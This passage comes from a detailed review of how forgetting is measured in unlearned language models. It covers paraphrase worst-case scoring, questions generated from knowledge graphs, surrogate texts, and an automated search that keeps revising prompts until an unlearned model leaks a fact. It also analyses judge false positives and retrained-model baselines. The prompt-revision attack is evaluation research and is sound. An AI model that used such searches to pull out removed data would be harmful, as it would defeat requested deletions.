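If the answers to ten wordings of a question were independent, a method with an average leak rate of 5% would have a worst-case rate of 40%. Real answers are not independent, because they come from the same model and concern the same fact. If one fact in twenty leaks under every wording and the rest never leak, the worst-case rate stays at 5%. If no fact leaks under more than one wording, it reaches 50%. The gap between the average and worst-case rates therefore shows whether the leaks come from a few facts that leak under most wordings or from many facts that each leak under only a few.

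Lucky guesses add up in the same way. TOFU includes yes-or-no questions, such as whether an invented author's books are available in other languages. A model that guessed at random on ten paraphrases would be right at least once 99.9% of the time. Singh and colleagues avoided this by asking for specific names, dates and places in their historical set. But that set used 15 paraphrases, each with and without the extra questions, for a total of 30 attempts. Even a 1% chance of guessing correctly on each attempt would produce a false leak for 26% of the facts:

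$$1 - 0.99^{30} \approx 0.26.$$

The same calculation applies to a judge that wrongly accepts 1% of incorrect answers. Wrongly rejecting correct answers matters less, because the judge would have to reject every leaking answer to hide a leak, while accepting one incorrect answer is enough to report a leak that isn't there. Worst-case scoring is therefore biased toward finding leaks, and the bias grows with the number of paraphrases. Paraphrases that accidentally contain a hint add to this bias. Singh and colleagues instructed the models that wrote their paraphrases to add no new information, but they don't describe checking whether the models complied.

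The judge seems to have made few errors in the historical test. JensUn scored 0%, meaning the judge found no leak in about 3,000 answers, though many of those were refusals, which are easy to mark. Replacing the judge with a newer model changed RMU's score by only one point. Plausible wrong answers, such as a date a year off, are harder to mark than refusals, so a low error rate for one method may not hold for another.

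The best way to check for all of these errors is to test a retrained model on the same paraphrases with the same judge. Skow and colleagues had retrained models but ranked their paraphrases by probability, while Singh and colleagues scored the worst case without a retrained model. A researcher could combine the two approaches on TOFU with little effort.

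## Tests generated from the documents to be forgotten

A publisher or newspaper that wants its novel or articles removed from a model names documents instead of a person. The tester then has the text to be forgotten and can draw questions from it. MUSE does this, but with only 100 questions on the forgotten BBC articles and 100 on the Harry Potter books. Some facts in such a text also appear in documents that the model may keep, and a model retrained on those documents could still answer questions about them. A tester who ignores this overlap will count those answers as leaks.

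In *Holistic Audit Dataset Generation for LLM Unlearning via Knowledge Graph Traversal*, Jiang, Zhai and colleagues (2025) tried to solve both problems by turning the documents into a knowledge graph. They published a revised version in March 2026 as *From Chaos to Clarity*. Shah and colleagues build their graph from the model's own answers instead of the documents.

### From documents to questions

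The method has three steps.

1. Extract the facts. A program splits the documents into passages, works out which name each pronoun refers to, and uses REBEL, a model trained to find entities and relations, to write triples. It does this separately for the forget documents and the retain documents.
2. Remove the overlap. The program deletes a triple from the forget graph if the retain graph contains the same two entities with the same relation.
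3. Write the questions. DeepSeek-V3, a large language model, receives each remaining triple with the passage it came from and writes up to five questions with answers.

Suppose a model must forget the novel *The Shining* but may keep a page describing the film's plot. REBEL might find five facts in the novel, two of which are also on the page.

| Fact in the novel | On the film page? | In the test? |
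|---|---|---|
| Jack Torrance is married to Wendy | Yes | No |
| The Overlook Hotel is in Colorado | Yes | No |
| The haunted room is number 217 | No (it is 237) | Yes |
| Jack's weapon is a roque mallet | No (it is an axe) | Yes |
| A boiler explosion destroys the hotel | No | Yes |

Jiang and colleagues report an average of four questions per fact, so the three remaining facts would yield about 12. If the unlearned model still names Jack's wife, the test no longer counts that as a leak.

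On MUSE, overlap removal cut both graphs by about a third, the news graph from 24,763 facts to 16,912 and the Harry Potter graph from 41,123 to 27,254. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that this step is approximate. If the film page yields the triple (Wendy Torrance, spouse, Jack Torrance) and the novel yields the same fact with the names reversed, the two don't match and the fact stays in the test.

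The questions can also cover facts outside the triple that the program checked. The prompt for DeepSeek-V3 includes a worked example based on a triple that links Lent to the Greek Orthodox Church. One of its two sample questions is about how long Lent lasts. The program never compares the length of Lent with the retain documents, and most language models would be able to answer the question from other training data.

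Jiang and colleagues manually checked the output for 100 passages from each collection. Only 76% of the extracted news facts and 61% of the Harry Potter facts were accurate. The question generator also received the passage, so it could correct some of these errors, and its answers were consistent with the text in 91% of cases for news and 84% for Harry Potter. At the latter rate, nearly 18,000 of the Harry Potter answers would be wrong. A wrong reference answer usually hides a leak, because a model that remembers the true fact is marked wrong.

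### Seven hundred times as many questions

The method produced 69,609 questions about the news articles and 111,855 about the Harry Potter books. Jiang and colleagues used them to test MUSE's original model and versions unlearned with gradient ascent, NPO and task vectors. They counted a reply as a leak if it contained every word of the expected answer. On the news articles, they found 4,688 leaks from the original model, compared with 33 using MUSE's own questions. They describe this as a 142-fold increase in detection power.

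However, they had asked about 700 times as many questions. The rate fell from 33% to 6.7%, so an average new question was much less likely to reveal anything than an average MUSE question. But by their other criterion, entailment, which compares meaning instead of wording, the original model's rate rose from 19% to 34%.

A fairer comparison uses the share of the original model's score on each list that remains after unlearning. For the Harry Potter books, that share is very different for the two lists.

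| Harry Potter books, all words of the answer present | MUSE (%) | New questions (%) | Share of original kept: MUSE | Share of original kept: new questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 25 | 4.2 | 100% | 100% |
| Gradient ascent with KLR | 6 | 3.1 | 24% | 74% |
| NPO with KLR | 4 | 3.1 | 16% | 73% |
| NPO with GDR | 0 | 1.3 | 0% | 30% |
| Task vectors | 25 | 4.2 | 100% | 99% |

Gradient ascent with KLR removed three quarters of what the original model could answer on MUSE's questions, but only a quarter on the new ones. These proportions are much stronger evidence than the raw counts that MUSE's short list overstated forgetting.

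This doesn't settle the matter, because the new questions may be easier to answer without having read the books. If most of the original model's 4.2% came from general knowledge or guessing, unlearning should leave most of it in place. The MUSE researchers had already trained a model without the forgotten books, and testing it on the new questions would have shown how much of the 4.2% depended on the books. Jiang and colleagues report no such score. They also kept the questions that the original model failed, which were over 90% of the list by the word criterion.

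A long list of questions is most useful for finding particular leaks. A random sample of 100 questions is enough to estimate a leak rate of 33% to within about nine points, but a publisher that wants to know which of its facts the model still reveals needs a question about each one.

### What removing the overlap changes

Jiang and colleagues measured the effect of the overlap by running the news test with and without the overlapping facts. The full test had 126,224 questions. Removing those facts cut the number of questions by 45% and the number of leaks by between 71% and 73% across the four unlearned models, so part of the drop in leaks comes from asking fewer questions.

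After unlearning with task vectors, the model gave a fully matching answer to 7.0% of the questions that stayed in the test and 23.5% of those removed (the second figure is calculated by subtraction). The higher rate for the removed questions is expected, because the facts they test also appear in documents that the model may keep. Removing these questions lowered the average word overlap with the right answer from 0.28 to 0.22.

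Overlap with permitted knowledge makes unlearning look worse because tests count that knowledge as a leak, so removing the overlap improves a method's measured forgetting. Jiang and colleagues rightly call the removed cases false positives, but they wrongly write that overlap makes tests overestimate how well unlearning works.

They also checked how much of their graph MUSE's questions cover. They counted a fact as covered if both of its entities appeared in the questions, and found that the questions covered 0.78% of the facts from the news articles and 7.11% of those from the books. Of the 2,922 facts covered in the books, 84% were also in the retain documents. This count is loose, because any question that names Harry and Hogwarts covers every fact that links the two, and 100 questions can't really test 2,922 facts. Even so, it is another reason to distrust small differences on the MUSE-Books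 test, where Shah and colleagues' results were already hard to reconcile with MUSE's own.

The deleted facts could be turned into retention questions, because the model is supposed to keep them and unlearning is likely to damage them. Jiang and colleagues leave tests of retention to future work. *BLUR* (2025) studies the overlap and, among other things, combines a forget question and a retain question in one prompt, as Thaker and colleagues did.

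### Surrogate texts

Questions about extracted facts miss some of what a model learns from a novel, such as its style or the feel of its world. In *The Erasure Illusion*, Jia, Li and colleagues (2025) test for this other learning with a "surrogate dataset" of new sentences that resemble what a model could learn from the forget set but don't appear in it. Their aim is to check the metrics that researchers use to judge unlearning. If a metric indicates that the model has forgotten the novel, it should indicate the same for text derived from the novel.

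They began with a fantasy novel, "Book X", that came out after Llama-3-8B's training data ends. They fine-tuned the model on Book X, 11 other novels and fan fiction for all 12, then unlearned Book X with NPO. Next they scored the fan fiction with Min-K%, a metric that estimates whether a text was in the training data. Fan-fiction sentences looked less forgotten the further they were from Book X in embedding space. (An embedding is the list of numbers that a model computes to represent a sentence, and similar sentences usually have embeddings close together.)

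The fan fiction was in the training data and was not part of what the model was meant to forget. A model retrained without Book X would still have been trained on the fan fiction, so a metric that detects training data should detect it. Jia and colleagues, however, see this as a failure of the metric.

The main experiment avoids this problem because the surrogate sentences are new. The researchers fine-tune a copy of the original model on the forget set. They then generate sentences and reword them repeatedly, favouring wording that the fine-tuned copy finds more probable and that lies far from the forget set in embedding space. A sentence has to pass three checks to stay:

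- Fine-tuning on the forget set raised its probability by more than it did for the bottom quarter of the forget set's own sentences.
- Its average distance from its 100 nearest neighbours in the forget set is at least 1.5 times the usual distance between forget-set sentences and their neighbours.
- The original model finds it about as fluent as the forget set.

Each surrogate set has about 100 sentences. The researchers built them for three models (Llama-3-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Zephyr-7B-beta) and three forget sets (Book X, toxic comments from the Civil Comments platform, and WMDP's biology texts). They unlearned each forget set from each model, once with NPO and once with RMU, and applied seven metrics to each of the 18 resulting models. The metrics measure such things as the probability of a sentence, signs that it was in the training data, and how easily the model relearns it, and none of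 them involves asking the model a question.

The gap between the two sets is the difference in average score divided by the typical spread of the scores:

$$d = \frac{\bar m_{\text{surrogate}} - \bar m_{\text{forget}}}{s_{\text{pooled}}}.$$

A positive gap means the surrogate sentences look less forgotten. Jia and colleagues call a metric inconsistent if the gap exceeds 0.5 in either direction, which happened in 77 of the 126 comparisons (61.1%).

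| Forget set (42 comparisons each) | Surrogates look less forgotten | Surrogates look more forgotten | Gap of 0.5 or less | Range of gaps in probability score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Book X | 38 | 0 | 4 | 1.36 to 2.13 |
| Toxic comments | 15 | 2 | 25 | 0.05 to 0.70 |
| WMDP biology | 15 | 7 | 20 | 0.28 to 0.98 |

The result is strong for the novel and mixed for the other two. In nine of the 77 inconsistent cases, the metric scored the surrogates as more forgotten than the original text. Eight of those nine came from one metric, which adjusts a sentence's probability for how well the sentence compresses.

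The size of the gap also depends on how distant the surrogates had to be. When the researchers lowered the threshold from 1.5 times the usual distance to the usual distance itself, most gaps on Llama shrank below 1 and some nearly vanished. A more serious problem is that a language model generated the surrogates. A model usually assigns higher probability to its own sentences than to a novelist's, so some of the gap could have existed before unlearning. Jia and colleagues report the gap only for unlearned models. Scores from the original model would show whether unlearning produced the gap, and scores from a model retrained without Book X would show how much of it reflects knowledge of the book.

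A large gap shows that a metric is unreliable for this purpose, but a small gap doesn't show that the metric is sound.

### Should the model forget related text?

A model that forgets Book X may still be allowed to keep much of what the surrogates contain. Fine-tuning on one fantasy novel makes fantasy prose in general more probable, and the 11 novels that the model was supposed to keep would have much the same effect. Jia and colleagues sorted all the novels by topic and did find that 90% of the surrogates from one experiment fell into topics dominated by Book X. That shows the surrogates are closer to Book X than to the other novels, but not that a model needs Book X to produce them.

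They answer the objection by saying that it depends on why someone wants the data removed. Models generalize from what they read, so people who request removal for copyright or safety reasons usually want the knowledge derived from a text removed as well as its sentences. If the goal is to delete exact data, such as a person's details, they say that surrogates don't apply. This division is reasonable, although they also cite the General Data Protection Regulation, a privacy law, as a case where derived knowledge should be removed. Their claim about copyright is also disputable, because copyright protects a novel's expression more than the ideas and genre conventions a reader takes from it.

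Peleg, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly*, define what a model should forget much more narrowly. The model should fail every phrasing of a question about a forgotten fact but keep all other facts, however closely related. In one of their tests, a model must forget the Challenger disaster, including that the space shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after liftoff, but should still know when Challenger first flew and what happened to the shuttle Columbia.

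The two standards can lead to opposite judgments of the same result. When Peleg and colleagues made a small Llama model unlearn the disaster using gradient ascent with GDR and an older training set, correct answers about closely related topics fell from 36.0% to 13.6%. They count that drop as damage, but a tester who wanted the model to lose everything it could have derived from the disaster reports might count some of it as success. So before anyone generates the test, the person requesting the unlearning has to specify which related knowledge the model should lose.

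### What the documents and the model each leave out

Questions drawn from documents can include facts that the model never learned, and they leave out whatever it learned elsewhere. Questioning the model about a subject avoids much of this, but it misses facts that the model knows and doesn't mention. For example, Shah and colleagues' graphs failed to cover a third of TOFU's questions.

In *Confess What You Know*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied the same mismatch in forget sets rather than in tests. They taught Llama-2-7B-Chat ten facts about each of 20 invented TOFU authors, then used gradient ascent to remove only five of them. The average probability of the right answer started near 1 and fell to 0.31 for the five requested facts and 0.62 for the five omitted ones. It also fell to 0.66 for facts about other authors, so most of the loss on the omitted facts was general damage. A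 test built from the request alone would have measured only the drop to 0.31, not how much the model retained about the same people.

Adding five facts per author that the model had never seen made the damage worse, and the probability for other authors fell to 0.41. In a test, a question about an unseen fact doesn't change the model, but it makes the forgetting score look better.

Asking the model also brings in false facts. Kim and colleagues compared three ways of getting a model to list what it knows about TOFU's fictional authors. With simple free recall, 91% of the listed facts were not among those the model had been taught. The share was still 54% with their own method, CONFS, which asks repeatedly, follows up on details such as a book's publication year, and drops inconsistent answers. They deliberately keep answers that are consistent but wrong, because a user would see them too.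 In a test, such answers would wrongly count as leaks, as they can in Shah and colleagues' framework.

Combining the two approaches can offset the weaknesses of each. A tester could take questions from the documents, drop those that the original model can't answer, and add questions based on facts that the model generates about the same subject without being asked for them. Under Jiang and colleagues' word criterion, this filter would have cut their 69,609 questions on the news articles to about 4,700. The added questions need more care if the unlearning request names only documents, because the model may have learned those facts from sources outside the request.

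## Prompts revised after each failure, and how leaks are scored

An adaptive test revises the question after each failure, unlike a fixed set of questions drawn from documents. Researchers can automate it with two helper models. One writes a prompt for the unlearned model, and the other, a judge, scores how much of the forgotten answer the reply contains. If the score is low, the first model revises the prompt, and this repeats until the score indicates a leak or the attempts run out. A fact counts as leaked if any attempt succeeds, as in worst-case scoring.

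### An automated search for leaks

In *REBEL*, Rybak, Batorski and colleagues (2026) built a search of this kind that makes up to 4,220 attempts per question. They ran it on 400 TOFU questions about 20 invented authors, using a Llama model with about a billion parameters, and on 100 of WMDP's biology questions, using Llama-3-8B-Instruct. For comparison, they asked each original question once and sampled 1,000 answers without revising the prompt.

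| Questions counted as leaks (%) | TOFU: original question | TOFU: 1,000 samples | TOFU: revised prompts | WMDP: original question | WMDP: 1,000 samples | WMDP: revised prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent with GDR | 0.0 | 1.8 | 8.3 | 21 | 24 | 31 |
| NPO | 4.8 | 18.8 | 36.3 | 25 | 44 | 60 |
| SimNPO | 2.0 | 45.3 | 60.0 | 22 | 26 | 33 |
| Trained to answer "I don't know" | 0.5 | 3.3 | 22.0 | 32 | 66 | 93 |
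| RMU | 0.3 | 1.8 | 16.5 | – | – | – |

For every method, revising the prompts found more leaks than sampling did. Revision had about four times as many attempts, but that probably doesn't explain the whole gap, because going from 500 samples to 1,000 added at most four percentage points on either benchmark.

The search also changed how the methods ranked. SimNPO leaked less than NPO on TOFU's original questions but far more once the search could revise them. On WMDP, the search found more leaks after NPO than after SimNPO. In Shah and colleagues' tests, however, generated questions barely changed the ranking.

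The leak rates themselves are harder to interpret, because the model that revises the prompts knows the correct answer. Its instructions forbid it to give the answer away, but some of it slips through. In one published example, the hidden answer is that the invented author Hina Ameen grew up in Karachi, whose varied landscape influenced her writing about geology. The revised prompts name Karachi, and the unlearned model describes the city's coast, mountains and deserts. It could have written this without remembering anything about Ameen. (It had also named Karachi in reply to the original question, where the city was not in the prompt, but the judge had missed that leak.)

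Another answer, that Rajeev Majumdar sets his novels in South Asia, is easy to guess from his name. A third example is better evidence because the author's name does not suggest the answer. A model that had declined to name Behrouz Rohani's genre later connected him with Star Wars, although the revised question hinted at a fictional universe.

The search can stop at the right reply only because the judge has the answer. Someone without the answer who sent thousands of prompts would receive many different replies and could not tell which was right. The leak rate is therefore the share of facts that the model can be made to state at least once, which may be much higher than the share that such a person could learn. A tester could measure the share that person could learn by checking, for each fact, whether the right answer comes up more often than any wrong one.

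On WMDP, the search succeeds when the correct option becomes the model's first choice. Blind guessing gives 25% on a single attempt, but a model that knows nothing might change its choice whenever the wording changes, so its score would rise as the search continued. In one published case, the revised prompt also asks a different question about the same options, so the original answer may no longer be correct. The search reached only 31% after gradient ascent with GDR, so success isn't automatic. Still, Rybak and colleagues report no results for a retrained model, so it is unclear how much of the 93% for the model trained to answer "I don't know" is recovered knowledge.

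### Forty questions asked in eight ways

In *Can LLMs Truly Forget?*, Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues (2026) applied REBEL's approach to a smaller set of questions. They fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on all of TOFU, then unlearned two of the authors it describes, Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti and Nikolai Abilov. The unlearning methods were NPO, SimNPO, RMU and AltPO, which trains the model to prefer a plausible invented answer to the true one.

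Each model answered TOFU's 40 questions about the two authors under eight groups of prompts, which used formats such as role play, multiple choice and text completion. A separate model revised the prompts that failed. The test produced 320 scored answers per method and 1,280 in total. The judge, a Llama model fine-tuned on TOFU, scored each answer from 0 to 1, and a score above 0.2 counted as a leak.

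| Method | Forget Quality | Leak rate, all eight groups (%) | Leak rate, "direct" group (%) | Leak rate, highest group (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NPO | 0.919 | 72.8 | 77.5 | 87.5 |
| SimNPO | 0.999 | 74.7 | 80.0 | 85.0 |
| AltPO | 0.919 | 75.3 | 80.0 | 90.0 |
| RMU | 0.765 | 84.3 | 82.5 | 95.0 |

None of the four unlearned models was detectably different from a retrained model as measured by Forget Quality, but their leak rates were close to the 87.5% that Gupta and colleagues report for the "unprotected base model". They conclude that a high Forget Quality score can create a false sense of security.

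That comparison depends on which model the base is, and the paper never specifies this. The base is more likely the model fine-tuned on TOFU, before any unlearning. *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* (2025) uses the term this way, and a model that never knew the facts would have nothing to protect. But the paper also uses "base language model" for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct before it was fine-tuned on TOFU. If that model scored 87.5%, a model could reach that score by guessing. All four unlearned models would then have scored below a model that had never read about either author, and their leak rates would not be evidence of remaining knowledge.

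### The prompts explain little of the leak rate

The "direct" group asks the question plainly, with a short instruction to answer it factually. Its leak rates were between 77.5% and 82.5% across the four methods. For three of them, the average over all eight groups was lower, so the more elaborate prompts were less effective on average than asking directly. The best group for each method beat the direct one by 5 to 12.5 points, which is two to five questions out of 40. Picking the best of eight groups after seeing the results would fairly often produce a gap that large by chance.

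The paper gives no leak rate for TOFU's questions exactly as written. That figure would show how much even the direct prompts increased leakage, especially if the search revised those too. The group names also don't reliably describe the prompts the models received. In the paper's published examples, the prompt from the multiple-choice group has no answer options, so the group's low leak rates (45% to 70%) may have little to do with multiple choice.

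Much of the difference between the two studies' leak rates probably comes from how they count leaks. In REBEL, up to 4,220 attempts made RMU leak on 16.5% of questions, while a direct prompt in Gupta and colleagues' test did so on 82.5%. Some difference is to be expected, because REBEL used a smaller model and unlearned 20 authors instead of two. But REBEL's judge was also much stricter, requiring a full name or a very close paraphrase. It treated answers scoring about 0.8 as not leaked, while Gupta and colleagues counted any score above 0.2 as a leak.

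### A birthplace that the surname gives away

The main example in *Can LLMs Truly Forget?* comes from SimNPO, which had a Forget Quality of 0.999. Asked in which city and country Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti was born, the unlearned model replied Kuwait City, Kuwait, which matched the true answer word for word. The judge gave the reply the maximum score of 1.000.

However, the surname means "the Kuwaiti", and Kuwait City is the country's capital. Suppose a model that had never read about this author would name Kuwait 90% of the time, and would then choose the capital 80% of the time. It would be right in

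$$0.90 \times 0.80 = 72\%$$

of cases. These figures are only illustrative, but they show how weak the evidence is. If a model that remembers the birthplace always gives it, the correct answer is only about 1.4 times as likely from that model as from one that is guessing (1 / 0.72).

Other questions about the same author are also easy to answer by guessing. One asks for his gender, which his first name suggests. Another, listed in *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026), asks what motivates him to keep writing French literature. The expected answer is partly that he appreciates French culture, which a model could guess from the question alone.

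Other facts are harder to guess than the birthplace. Nobody would infer from Al-Kuwaiti's name that his father was a florist and his mother a game developer. The strongest evidence in the paper is about the other author, Abilov. After NPO, one prompt made the model repeat TOFU's 27-word answer about how the professions of Abilov's parents influenced his writing, although the prompt contained none of that answer. A retrained model would almost never produce the same sentence by chance, so some of the information clearly survived.

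The four models also tended to leak on different questions. Across the 320 combinations of prompt group and question, the correlation between two models' scores ranged from −0.02 to 0.29. If easy guesses caused most of the leaks, all four models should have leaked on the same questions, so guessing is unlikely to be the whole explanation. But random variation in the prompts and answers would also lower the correlations.

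A judge can exclude easy guesses by using a narrower definition of a leak. *Scalable and Robust LLM Unlearning by Correcting Responses with Retrieved Exclusions* defines a leak as information that nobody could infer from the question alone. Under this rule, a judge would count the florist as a leak but not Kuwait City. But the judge would have to decide what can be inferred, while a retrained model would show directly what a model can guess.

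### Subtracting a retrained model's score

Gupta and colleagues used a retrained model to calculate Forget Quality but did not test it on the adversarial prompts. This matters for their main conclusion because the two scores they contrast may not conflict. Forget Quality compares the unlearned model with the retrained one, while the leak rate is a raw score. If the retrained model also "leaked" on 75% of the prompts, an unlearned model could match it closely and still have a leak rate of 75%.

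To measure surviving access, Skow and colleagues subtract the retrained model's score before comparing the unlearned model with the original. The same method works for leak rates. The table shows the share of leakage that survives by this measure for three possible leak rates of the retrained model, assuming the 87.5% is the original model's rate.

| Method | Retrained model at 5% | Retrained model at 40% | Retrained model at 70% |
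|---|---|---|---|
| NPO | 82% | 69% | 16% |
| SimNPO | 84% | 73% | 27% |
| AltPO | 85% | 74% | 30% |
| RMU | 96% | 93% | 82% |

The published leak rates fit two conclusions, depending on the floor. If the floor is 5%, all four methods mostly failed, but if it is 70%, NPO removed most of what the test could detect and RMU is clearly the worst of the four.

*Cascade* (2026), a paper on a new unlearning method, gives some idea of how high a model can score without having learned the answers. It includes a retrained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct tested on the same 40 questions in their original form, with answers scored by word overlap. The original model scored 0.986 and the retrained model 0.413. A retrained model scores this high because it learned from the other 198 authors how TOFU's answers are worded. When asked about a writer's parents, it will produce a sentence with the right structure but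 invented jobs.

| Word overlap on the 40 questions, *Cascade* | Score | Share of original model's score | Share after subtracting the retrained model's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| NPO | 0.437 | 44% | 4% |
| AltPO | 0.612 | 62% | 35% |
| RMU | 0.747 | 76% | 58% |
| SimNPO | 0.891 | 90% | 83% |

NPO appears to leave almost half of the original score, but a retrained model would score nearly as much. SimNPO still seems to fail after the correction. These percentages don't apply to Gupta and colleagues' models, which came from different training runs, but they show that the correction can change the verdict on one method and barely affect the verdict on another.

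*Cascade* also includes a control for reworded questions, using five kinds of prompt and TOFU's largest forget set. By word overlap, the retrained model, which sets the floor, scored 0.304, or 68% of the original's 0.445. By a stricter count, which required the reply to contain the right answer or a known alias, the retrained model scored 0.32% and the original 9.27%. The strict count almost eliminates lucky guesses but misses most of what the original model knew. On that count, SimNPO scored 5.38%, far above the floor, and NPO scored zero.

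Earlier work has also used retrained models in this way. *Offset Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2024) took the retrained model's word overlap on the forget set, rather than zero, as its target. *Auditable Unlearning for LLMs* (2026) uses a retrained model to check an attack that tries to tell questions about forgotten authors from questions about newly invented ones, using only the replies. Against the retrained model, the attack does no better than chance, as it should. Against an 8-billion-parameter model trained with DPO to prefer "I don't know", it ranks a forgotten question above a new one 88% of the time. The attack detects that unlearning took place without recovering the forgotten fact, and the chance-level result on the retrained model shows that the signal comes from the unlearning.

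### What the judge mistakes for a leak

In the first of two checks on their judge, Gupta and colleagues compared its scores with word overlap across all 1,280 answers and found a correlation of 0.924. This shows that the two measures agree, but not that either is accurate. In one case, the true answer is that Al-Kuwaiti's father was a florist and his mother a game developer, but the unlearned model's reply was that they were an architect and a journalist. Both jobs are wrong, yet the reply contains 11 of the true answer's 14 words in the same order. The judge gave it 0.739, so both measures gave a wrong answer a high score.

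For the second check, one of the researchers labelled ten answers without seeing the judge's scores. The labels matched the scores for seven of the ten.

| Unlearned model's reply | Person's label | Judge's score |
|---|---|---|
| Al-Kuwaiti is male | Clear leak | 0.953 |
| Wrong jobs for Al-Kuwaiti's parents | No leak | 0.739 |
| Al-Kuwaiti won the Prix Goncourt | Clear leak | 0.646 |
| Influence of Abilov's parents, word for word | Clear leak | 0.629 |
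| Themes of Abilov's books, word for word | Clear leak | 0.412 |
| Influence of Abilov's identity, partly right | Partial leak | 0.214 |
| Wrong genre for Abilov | No leak | 0.213 |
| Abilov identifies as LGBTQ+ | Clear leak | 0.190 |
| Wrong titles for Abilov's books | No leak | 0.189 |
| No information about Al-Kuwaiti | No leak | 0.150 |

The judge counted the wrong jobs and the wrong genre as leaks, and it missed the correct statement about Abilov's identity, which came with a long string of disclaimers. Changing the threshold would not solve the problem, because the wrong jobs scored higher than five of the six real leaks, and any threshold that excluded them would also exclude those five. No threshold classifies more than eight of the ten correctly. The chosen threshold of 0.2 is also only slightly above the 0.150 that the judge gave to a reply with no information.

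The researchers chose the ten answers to cover different methods, prompts and scores, so, as they caution, seven out of ten is not an estimate of the judge's accuracy. But of the four replies the person labelled as no leak, the judge counted two as leaks. If it did something similar across the full set, a large share of the reported leaks would be false. Even the person's labels don't account for guessing. The question that produced the partial leak mentions Abilov's LGBTQ+ identity, so a model could give a partly correct answer without remembering him.

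An automated search makes false positives more serious because it keeps trying until the judge reports a leak. If REBEL's judge wrongly accepted one reply in 10,000, and its errors were independent, a full search of 4,220 attempts would report a false leak for about a third of the questions:

$$1 - 0.9999^{4220} \approx 0.34.$$

The judge seems to have done better than this in at least one case. The search found leaks on only 8.3% of TOFU questions after gradient ascent with GDR, so by the same calculation the judge wrongly accepted at most about one reply in 50,000 from that model. The limit could be higher for models that give more fluent answers.

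Rybak and colleagues had a person review some of the judge's scores and found no false positives among those of 0.95 or above. They argue that the judge's errors mainly make the reported leak rates too low. But they also describe a false positive in which the model made up a title for the next book by the invented author Moshe Ben-David, and the judge counted this as a leak. TOFU's answer to that question is that nobody knows whether he is working on a new book.

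### A low leak rate in seven other languages

Gupta and colleagues also translated the 40 questions into seven languages. They rejected one poor Japanese translation, which left 279 questions, and the four unlearned models gave 1,116 answers. Only 33 of these (2.95%) counted as leaks. They conclude that adversarial prompts in English expose far more information than plain questions in other languages.

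The two tests score answers differently. For the translated questions, an answer counts as a leak if its word overlap with the true answer exceeds 0.3. TOFU's answers are in English, and the paper describes translating only the questions. If the models answered in the language of the question, the test compared Hindi or Arabic text with English sentences, and a correct answer could score close to zero.

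*Multilingual Amnesia* (2026) contains an example of a leak that such a test would miss. After unlearning in English, a model asked in English about Al-Kuwaiti's awards named the wrong one. Asked in French, it correctly replied in French that he had won the Prix Goncourt. TOFU's English answer has 15 words, and only four of them ("Basil", "Mahfouz", "Prix" and "Goncourt") appear in the French reply in the same order. By a simple word count, the overlap is 0.27, so a test with a threshold of 0.3 would record this leak as successful forgetting.

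The results by language fit this explanation. The leak rate was 10% in German, 5% in Spanish, 2.5% to 5% in French, 2.5% in Chinese, and zero in Arabic, Hindi and Japanese. Apart from one Chinese question per model, leaks appeared only in languages that share an alphabet and many names with English. German also had four leaks for each of the four methods, although the methods had leaked on different questions in English. This could happen if the same few answers, perhaps those made up mostly of names, passed the threshold whichever model gave them.

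Poor knowledge of the facts in other languages could produce the same pattern, because the models had learned about the authors only in English. Testing the original model on the translated questions would help separate the two explanations. If that model also scored about 3%, the test could not have detected forgetting in any of the unlearned models. Gupta and colleagues report no such score. They acknowledge that they never checked the threshold against human judgements and that the two leak rates are not directly equivalent.

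A threshold of 0.3 would also be too low for English answers, since the retrained model in *Cascade* had an average overlap of 0.413 on the same 40 questions. The 2.95% is therefore weak evidence that translation is safe, especially since Skow and colleagues found that over a third of the access survived in other languages after RMU. They translated the answers as well as the questions and compared the results with retrained models.
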